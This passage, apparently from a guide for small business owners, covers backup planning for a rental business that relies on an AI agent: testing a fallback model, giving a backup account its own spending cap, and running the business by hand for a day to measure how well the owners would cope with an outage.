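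Next, the owners test a switch to another provider's model by repeating their earlier test of 30 past requests. They look for kinds of request that the old model handled and the new one doesn't. Standing instructions often need rewording for a new model, and it is much better to discover this before an outage than during one. The backup account needs some credit and, if possible, a different cloud company behind it. It should also have its own spending cap, because its login could be stolen while nobody is watching the account.

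The most revealing test is to do the work by hand for a day. The owners of the rental business could try this on a busy Saturday in May, with the agent switched off and its logins suspended. They would answer guests, move a booking, send the door codes, pay the cleaner and work out one refund from the written policy. They would also write down every password they had to hunt for and every question they couldn't answer. They could solve many of these problems by keeping a nightly copy of the next two weeks' arrivals, with phone numbers, where both owners can open it without the agent.

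The time the work takes also shows how well the owners could handle a longer outage. If the day's work takes three hours, they can get through an outage of almost any length. If they are still answering guests at midnight, they need either someone they can call on in August or fewer jobs that only the agent can do. Repeating the day every three months takes four Saturdays a year, a noticeable share of the free time the agent gave them.
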